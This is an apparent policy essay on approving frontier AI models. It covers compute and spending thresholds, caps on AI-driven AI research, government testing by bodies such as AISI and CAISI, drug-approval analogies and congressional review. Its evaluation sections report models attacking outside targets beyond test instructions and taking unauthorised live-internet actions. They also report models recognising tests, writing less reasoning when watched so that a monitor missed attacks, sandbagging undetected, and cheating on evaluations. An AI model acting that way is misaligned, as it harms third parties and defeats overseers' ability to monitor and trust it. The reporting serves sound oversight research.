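Officials also couldn't supervise internal use by approving each of Heron's actions. Infobae reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. A regulator would instead have to approve the monitoring system, inspect samples of its work, and be able to suspend internal use if the system failed.

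### What a 10^26 threshold misses

A rule on training has to define which runs it covers, and most laws do this by counting operations. A company with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations and about six days to perform 10^25. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 as its threshold, as do SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The EU and Anthropic's June framework use 10^25.

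Compute is an attractive basis for requiring approval because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the amount. But Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on more computing power, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers made large gains in efficiency.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A rule that required approval only above 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic train most of the Claude models it released in 2026 without approval.

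Such a rule might still have covered the most dangerous models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter argued that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Anthropic's statement. According to the discussion, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, so the company did not simply leave out part of the work.

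Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also found that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. A lower threshold alone might not have changed that. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and breaking into a company's computers may not injure anyone.

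McCandlish defended Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 by saying that it might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is true, Anthropic is lobbying for a rule that would affect it more than most of its competitors, which is unusual, but outsiders can't check the claim while other companies keep their figures secret.

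Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that the pretraining computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. It argues that the true rate for recent models, including training after pretraining, is between 16-fold and 60-fold. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after about two years at the older rate, or after seven to ten months at the newer rates.

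A low threshold also covers many runs that are no longer worrying. Belfield puts GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold, although much better models are now widely available. Compute is therefore a poor way to decide who needs permission, but a reasonable way to decide who must notify the government, since little is lost if the model turns out to be harmless.

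### Spending, loss and capability

Lawmakers could choose a different trigger, or combine several.

| Trigger | When the company knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before the run | Efficient models, and small ones that learn from a stronger model's answers |
| The company's spending | Before the run | A dangerous model from a small company |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast before the run, then as a measurement during it | Abilities that the model gains in later training |
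| Measured capability | Once there is a checkpoint to test | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |
| Automated AI research | While the company uses its models | A dangerous model that does no AI research |

Spending is hard to hide, and a spending threshold doesn't become outdated when training becomes more efficient, but it identifies companies rather than models. A proposed California initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists $500 million a year of AI research spending among its tests of a company's size. Anthropic would pass that mark in under two months even if only a tenth of its recent computing bill was for research. The initiative adds a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

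The cost of a single run is a worse test than a company's total spending. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered some altered versions of large models only if the alteration cost more than $10 million at average market prices (California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). As chips become cheaper, the cost of the same dangerous alteration could fall below $10 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

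Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains that compute misses. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models.

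Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but thinks loss alone would be a bad basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on a combined index of capabilities, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are also hard to compare between companies, because different test data and different ways of dividing up text give different scores.

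Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors. Measured capability is closest to what the public cares about, but it can't be used to decide whether a run may start. A workable law could use spending to determine which companies it covers, require those companies to report large runs and pass a security inspection, and then use test results to determine which models need permission for internal use.

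### Limits on AI that builds AI

The newest proposals would regulate what a company does with its models as well as how it trains them. In November 2026 a report from California's government recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Independent evaluators would check companies throughout training. If a company couldn't prove that it met the state's standards, a court could block it from developing any more models until it did, so only companies that had already failed a check would face a veto on training.

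Compliance with a cap is easier to measure than a model's danger, though still not easy to measure. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else. A cap would also weaken over time. If the state let Heron's developer use only 20% of its computing power for AI research, and the next version of Heron could do the same research with half the computation, the company could do twice as much research without exceeding the cap.

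An outright ban would be even harder to define. If it covered only research without human input, a company could comply by having one engineer click "approve" at each step. If it covered any use of AI in AI research, it would forbid more than 90% of Anthropic's current R&D, including safety work. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would prohibit the feared result instead, but officials would still have to recognise when a model was about to reach it.

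Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a more limited response. The government would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to wider use of existing models. They aren't sure even this would do more good than harm, partly because the government might do it badly. Their proposal would at least give officials time to learn how to measure automated research before they had to restrict it.

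California may not have much of that time. Wiblin thinks AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. That is an aggressive forecast, but a law the state passed next year would not normally take effect until January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, or pass it by a simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has welcomed the report's plans for standards, verification, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, but did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement.

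## Can a public body tell whether a model is safe enough?

Government testers can often show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the ability may appear only with a better prompt, more computing power or a longer attempt. A public body that reviewed Heron could therefore trust evidence of a dangerous ability more than a failure to find one.

### What reviewers do

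A capability test measures what Heron can do when its safeguards are off. Reviewers might give it a flawed program and see whether it can write code that takes control of it, or describe a failed virus experiment and compare its advice with virologists' advice. Success is strong evidence that Heron has the ability, unless it cheated or the answer was in its training data. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the reviewers may not have brought out everything it can do.

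OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of the model's hacking ability that gave different results. Irregular, a security company, gave the model 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. It solved 86 of them but never broke into a target with all its normal protections in place. OpenAI's own experts told the model to attack a widely used browser, let it run up to 64 subordinate agents and gave it no advice. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. A reviewer who saw only Irregular's results might have put Astra below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

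Biology tests are less direct. Reviewers can't responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen and then see whether the pathogen works, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63%. It had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so whether Astra passed it depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

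Reviewers also try to get harmful help from Heron with its safeguards on. If they find a jailbreak, they have proved there is a weakness, and the company can try to fix it. Reviewers and the company may still disagree about how serious it is, as officials and Anthropic did over Fable 5. Reviewers learn less if they find nothing. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. At that upper limit, criminals who made a million attempts would succeed about 3,000 times. Real attackers would probably do better, since they build on attempts that nearly worked.

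The third method is to examine the company's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough. The company might argue that Heron can't help an untrained person make a pathogen, or that it can but the safeguards would stop it. The reviewer can see which steps the conclusion depends on and ask for better evidence on the weakest one. But she may not notice a danger that the company leaves out. Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

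### What recent government tests found

In spring 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a complete attack required 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

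Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

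A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official still relying on the earlier failure would have been using outdated evidence.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, this time to see whether it would stay within its instructions. OpenAI let AISI read the model's raw reasoning. The testers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access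 more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. OpenAI planted tempting targets near very difficult hacking problems and found that Astra never attacked them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of runs. Both tests seem reasonable, so a regulator who relied on only one could have misjudged whether the new model was better behaved. AISI also had too little time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

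In the United States, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI could download the model and run it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, compared the model with others on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

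GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The evaluation gave useful warnings about the model, but anyone could already download it.

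Independent tests also help because developers can choose tests that make their models look good. DeepSeek's V4 model seemed roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but it was behind them on a set of tests that CAISI had chosen in advance.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given the short testing period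 and the high rate of evaluation awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

Evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't prove that it behaves differently as a result. OpenAI has more direct evidence that awareness of monitoring can change behaviour. It told Astra to attack a planted target while a second model monitored Astra's written reasoning, and the monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions. Although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, it wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed many more attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all the attacks.

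A model might also do badly on a test on purpose to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged secretly. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show that it can hide its abilities but not that it would choose to.

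One OpenAI test is more reassuring. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each take the next step. Astra's work raised 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol's. The difference was about the same after OpenAI left out every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in about 10% of these replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests, probably because the tasks came from real work. A public body could use the same method, but it would need the company's private records.

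A model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down, which makes clean results hard to interpret. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. High scores can also mislead, because models may cheat to get them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

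### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose 2% of frontier models are unacceptably dangerous, and a review catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the review flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or about 14%, are dangerous.

If the government blocks all 114 flagged models, the public loses the benefits of every one but avoids harm from only 16. Blocking them is therefore worthwhile only if the expected harm from a dangerous model is more than about seven times the benefit of releasing a model. In the earlier example, releasing Heron would bring $15 billion in benefits, so blocking models like it would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from a dangerous one were more than about $107 billion. A $10 trillion catastrophe is far above that threshold, but a $50 billion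 cyberattack is below it.

The review also passes 4 dangerous models along with 882 safe ones. Blocking these 886 models too would be worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model were more than about 220 times the benefit of a typical model. The review is useful when this ratio of harm to benefit is between about 7 and 220. If the ratio is lower, the government should allow even the flagged models, and if it is higher, the government should block every model until the tests improve.

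The table shows how this changes with better tests or a second review. The second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes.

| Type of review | Dangerous models blocked, out of 20 | Safe models blocked, out of 980 | Share of blocked models that are dangerous | Harm needed to justify blocking, as a multiple of lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, as above | 16 | 98 | 14% | 7.1 |
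| One review that catches 95% of dangerous models | 19 | 98 | 16% | 6.2 |
| One review that wrongly flags only 2% of safe models | 16 | 20 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Two reviews, and both must flag a model | 13 | 10 | 57% | 1.8 |
| Two reviews, and either can flag a model | 19 | 186 | 9% | 10.7 |

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a warning much more than catching a few more dangerous models does, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A second review of every flagged model has a similar effect, but it lets more dangerous models through. If the harm would be catastrophic, the policy in the last row may be best despite its many false alarms.

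The second review helps much less if it repeats the first one's tests. For example, if 10 of the 20 dangerous models behaved well whenever they recognised a test, both reviewers might miss all 10. A single review would then catch only 8 of the 20.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and it would take a long time to find out. If companies released 20 frontier models a year and 2% were dangerous, an agency would see only about four dangerous models in a decade, too few to show whether it was catching 80% of them or 50%.

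### Why medicines are easier to judge

People who want approval for AI often compare it with drug approval. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined the comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments, and the decision to license its product depends partly or wholly on the results. They think simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms, the risks may spread from one system to another, and several companies may share the work of building and using a model.

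The FDA approves a particular molecule at a particular dose, but Heron would change whenever its developer updated it, gave it new tools or adjusted its safeguards. When OpenAI asked Astra to demonstrate attacks on software flaws, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted security professionals. For a regulator these are almost two different products, so an approval would have to specify the version, the settings and who may use them.

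The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease, although doctors can prescribe it for others. Trials can then test whether the benefits outweigh the side effects for patients with that disease. It is much harder to list what people might do with Heron. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

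Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then several hundred patients, and finally a few thousand. Internal deployment, limited release and general release could serve as similar stages for Heron, but they would reveal less, because a drug's side effects appear in the people who take it, while Heron's worst harm might come from one user in ten million. Giving the model to 20 well-behaved companies would probably not reveal that danger.

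The tests are also more stable in medicine. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the real drug, so expectations can't easily distort the result. AI developers can't yet reliably stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. AI tests also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the newer estimate predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

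Supporters of approval accept much of this. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme in which only the largest AI projects would need approval, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. It lists reliable experiments and clear standards for deployment among the main difficulties. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of independent verification organisations, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that researchers can't yet tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. She wants a market of private verifiers that would pay for better tests.

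Even with good trials, the FDA has made serious mistakes in both directions. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. The FDA has also been too slow. When it approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it said the drug could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year, which suggests that thousands of people had died in each year of waiting.

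The best evidence on balancing speed and safety comes from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers and set target dates for decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before their target dates were more likely to have safety problems later. These findings suggest that hiring more reviewers is a better way to speed up decisions than rushing the existing ones.

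Nobody has made a comparable count of the lives lost because a government delayed an AI model. Officials had five years to notice the harm from Vioxx, and they might have less time in an AI catastrophe. The drug evidence is a good reason to take the harm caused by delay seriously, but it doesn't show that faster approval would be worthwhile if one mistake could kill millions.

### Does CAISI have the money and people?

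CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that this is too little to assess models systematically and asks for at least $100 million. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act called for the same amount. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure averaged more than $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and CAISI's current annual budget would cover just over three hours of it.

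CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for 50 specialists and no computing, if each specialist cost $300,000 a year including overheads. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before its release. At an assumed $3 an hour, doing the same work for one model would cost CAISI $2.1 million, about a seventh of its budget. With $100 million, it could spend $3 million on computing for each of 20 models and still employ about 130 people. But ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, so CAISI might struggle to fill those jobs.

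More money also wouldn't guarantee access, because developers control what testers receive. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with developers in May 2026 that let CAISI test models before and after release. Arrangements like these can give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. For example, CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards off. But while testing Astra, AISI found that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long hacking runs. If companies keep providing so few summaries, AISI may find it harder to monitor the model in later tests.

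Testers also depend on developers' advice, as CAISI did when it tested GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's experts on hand. Such advice can make a test more accurate. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, the scores were 5–10% lower. But a tester who needs the company to explain how to get good results may not notice if the company holds something back.

OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology says this would close the gap in expertise quickly, but that the government could instead acquire the people and methods itself. She also thinks that, with only about five frontier companies to test, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

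Secret intelligence is the government's main advantage, but it is hard to use. Khan writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring it into model testing don't yet exist in usable form. Sexton expects private auditors to have even more trouble getting classified information than an agency would.

Government laboratories also have to be secure. In 2026 AISI found that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. If CAISI had more money and more models to test, it would have to spend part of that money on preventing similar incidents.

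## Should legislators themselves be consulted, or vote?

How much risk the public should accept from Heron in return for its benefits is a political judgement that even perfect tests wouldn't settle. Voters elect legislators to make such judgements. Legislators could write general rules and leave decisions about each model to an agency, or they could ask to be briefed on Heron before its release. The law could also give them a fixed period in which to object, or prohibit Heron's release until they voted to approve it.

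Legislatures ordinarily write general rules, as in SB 53 and the pending federal bills. When legislators are briefed, object or approve, they become involved in a decision about a single product. This is unusual, but it has happened with weapons, reactors and medical treatments.

### Why one chamber can't have a veto

Congress cannot legally give either house, or a committee, the power to block a release by its own vote, though that would be the simplest way to give Congress a say. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legal force of such "legislative vetoes", which Congress had written into hundreds of statutes from 1932 onwards.

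Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would have caused him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a suspension. The House of Representatives cancelled the suspensions for Chadha and five others without a debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which only legislation can do, and that legislation has to pass both houses and go to the president. A House vote to block Heron would change the rights of Heron's developer in the same way.

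The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes how courts then blocked the obvious ways around the ruling. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court rejected a veto exercised by both houses without the president. It later struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could veto plans for Washington's airports, even though they nominally served as individuals. Congress therefore couldn't put a few senators on a board that licensed AI models.

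Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes anyway, nearly 1,000 of them between the ruling and the end of 2013. No court would enforce them, but agencies often comply because their budgets depend on the committees that hold the vetoes. An AI company depends on Congress much less, so an unenforceable veto over Heron would probably achieve little.

Congress can still lawfully require reports, make officials wait before they act, and give itself fast procedures for passing a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the president signs it. It can also give a power an expiry date, so that officials have to ask Congress to renew it.

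A report-and-wait rule needs an official decision that it can delay. No federal official currently has to approve Heron, so Congress would have to either create a licence first or impose the waiting period directly on the company.

### Arms sales and reactors

Arms sales are the best-tested example. The president has to notify Congress 30 calendar days before the government concludes a large sale to most countries, such as one of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more. The period is 15 days for NATO members and five other allies. When a private company is the seller, similar rules require the State Department to wait before it issues the export licence, which makes them a fairly close model for an AI release.

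Congress can stop an arms sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has never stopped one this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 274 resolutions against sales between 1974 and May 2022. Only one of the joint resolutions became law, and it led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73–22 to block the sale and the House 356–62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the most controversial weapons, portable Stinger missiles. The Senate then voted 66–34 to override him, one vote short of two-thirds, and the rest of the sale went ahead. In 2019 both houses voted to block several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the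 resolutions and the Senate again failed to override.

More recent attempts have failed at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the Senate voted 59–40 against advancing a resolution to stop a sale of bulldozers to Israel, and 63–36 against one on bombs (Newsmax, *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales*, 2026). Senator Sanders, who forced the votes, had still gained support since the previous year, when only 15 senators backed similar resolutions (Bernard, *Nearly all Senate Democrats vote to block Israel arms sales*).

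Congress has more influence than the formal record shows, because much of the bargaining happens before the 30 days begin. The State Department tells the foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a member objects by placing a "hold", the department generally doesn't go ahead until it has dealt with the objection, although the law allows it to. Legislators have delayed some sales this way and changed the contents of others.

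The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did this in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* warns that presidents are using these emergency waivers more often. A similar exception for AI would be hard to avoid, since the government might urgently need a model to defend against an attack, but the exception would need tight limits.

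Agreements to export nuclear reactors and fuel get a longer review. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) describes 30 days of consultation with the foreign affairs committees, followed by 60 days in which Congress can act. The president must submit a public assessment, with a classified annex, of whether the agreement could help spread nuclear weapons. The committees must hold hearings, and a committee that hasn't reported on a resolution on the agreement after 45 days is discharged from considering it.

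The law sets nine conditions for these agreements, including international inspections. An agreement that meets them takes effect unless Congress enacts a disapproval. If the president waives a condition, the agreement can take effect only if Congress enacts an approval. All the agreements now in force followed the first procedure, and Congress has never blocked one by disapproval. In 2008 President Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia after Russia's war with Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect the following January.

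This arrangement would suit AI better than the arms sale rules. Most models that met published safety conditions could go ahead without a vote, while an administration that wanted to waive a condition for a favoured company would have to persuade both houses. But the nuclear clock would be a bad model to copy, because it stops during long recesses and restarts when a Congress ends. An AI model submitted in November of an election year might have to wait until the spring.

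### Heron goes to Congress

Suppose Congress creates a licence for frontier models and copies the 30-day review from the arms sale rules. On 1 March the licensing agency decides that Heron is safe enough and sends its assessment to Congress, but it can't issue the licence until 31 March. If two weeks' delay costs $300 million, as in the earlier example, the wait costs about $640 million.

On 4 March a senator who thinks the agency has overlooked a danger introduces a resolution of disapproval. The committee has ten days to report it, after which she can ask the full Senate to take it up. Debate can last no more than ten hours. If both houses pass the resolution by 24 March, which would be very fast, the president still has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The agency could therefore issue the licence before the president had decided. The law could extend the waiting period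 while a resolution was on the president's desk. At least one statute already does this, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether such extensions are constitutional.

The president would probably veto the resolution, because their own administration approved Heron. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if every member voted. Either 146 representatives or 34 senators could therefore save Heron's licence. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

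| Rule | Votes needed to keep Heron in the laboratory | If Congress doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, and the president agrees | A majority of both houses | The agency can issue the licence |
| Disapproval, and the president vetoes it | Two-thirds of both houses | The agency can issue the licence |
| Required approval | A majority of either house | Heron stays in the laboratory |

Required approval would give Congress far more power, and a veto would rarely matter because the president would want the resolution to pass. But Congress can fail to approve something without meaning to reject it. Leaders might not find time for a vote, or a senator might delay it to win a concession on something else. If companies submitted 20 models a year and the Senate debated each for ten hours, the debates would take 200 hours a year, and developers update their models much more often than 20 times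 a year.

A waiting period would do some good even if Congress almost never blocked a model. The agency would have to explain its decision to people who might object, and a senator's questions might lead it to add a condition to the licence. A briefing and a written reply would probably provide most of this benefit without having to delay every release by a month.

### A city council and a parliament

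Elected bodies have voted on risky science before, and two of the best-known cases went fairly well.

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous work on recombinant DNA, research that scientists had briefly paused before the Asilomar conference. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was alarmed, and the city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but the council asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. It later extended the moratorium, and the city set up a review board of residents.

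None of the board's eight members worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a man who ran a heating oil business. They heard from scientists on both sides for months and staged a mock trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. On 7 February the council voted unanimously to adopt rules along these lines. The rules also applied to private laboratories, while the federal guidelines covered only federally funded research. The rules evidently didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

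The British case concerned mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain serious diseases. The child has a small amount of the donor's DNA, which a girl can pass on to her own children. A 2008 law let ministers permit the treatment by regulation, but only if both houses of Parliament approved. Ministers first commissioned three scientific reviews and a public consultation.

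On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons debated the regulations for 90 minutes and approved them by 382 votes to 128, with the parties letting their members vote according to conscience. On 24 February the House of Lords rejected, by 280 votes to 48, a proposal to send the matter to a joint committee first, and then approved the regulations. The fertility regulator still had to license each clinic and approve each patient before any treatment could go ahead. It licensed the first clinic in 2017, and in 2025 doctors reported the birth of eight babies.

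Both cases suggest that people without technical training can make a sensible decision if they have time and hear from scientists who disagree with each other. In both, elected members decided about a kind of activity and left individual cases to others. A legislature could likewise vote on whether companies may ever publish the weights of AI models that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and leave a regulator to judge whether Heron is such a model.

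The pace is much harder to copy. Cambridge took seven months from its first moratorium to its final rules, and Britain took more than six years from the enabling law to the vote. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A legislature that needed seven months for each model would usually still be discussing it after the developer had replaced it.

The risks also differed. Doctors could offer mitochondrial donation to a few families and watch the results, while a company that publishes a model's weights can't limit them to a few users first. Nobody had $10 billion at stake in the Cambridge or British votes. Scientists there could also discuss most of the evidence in public, whereas some of the evidence on Heron would be classified and some would tell attackers how to misuse the model.

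### Approving what the government does with AI

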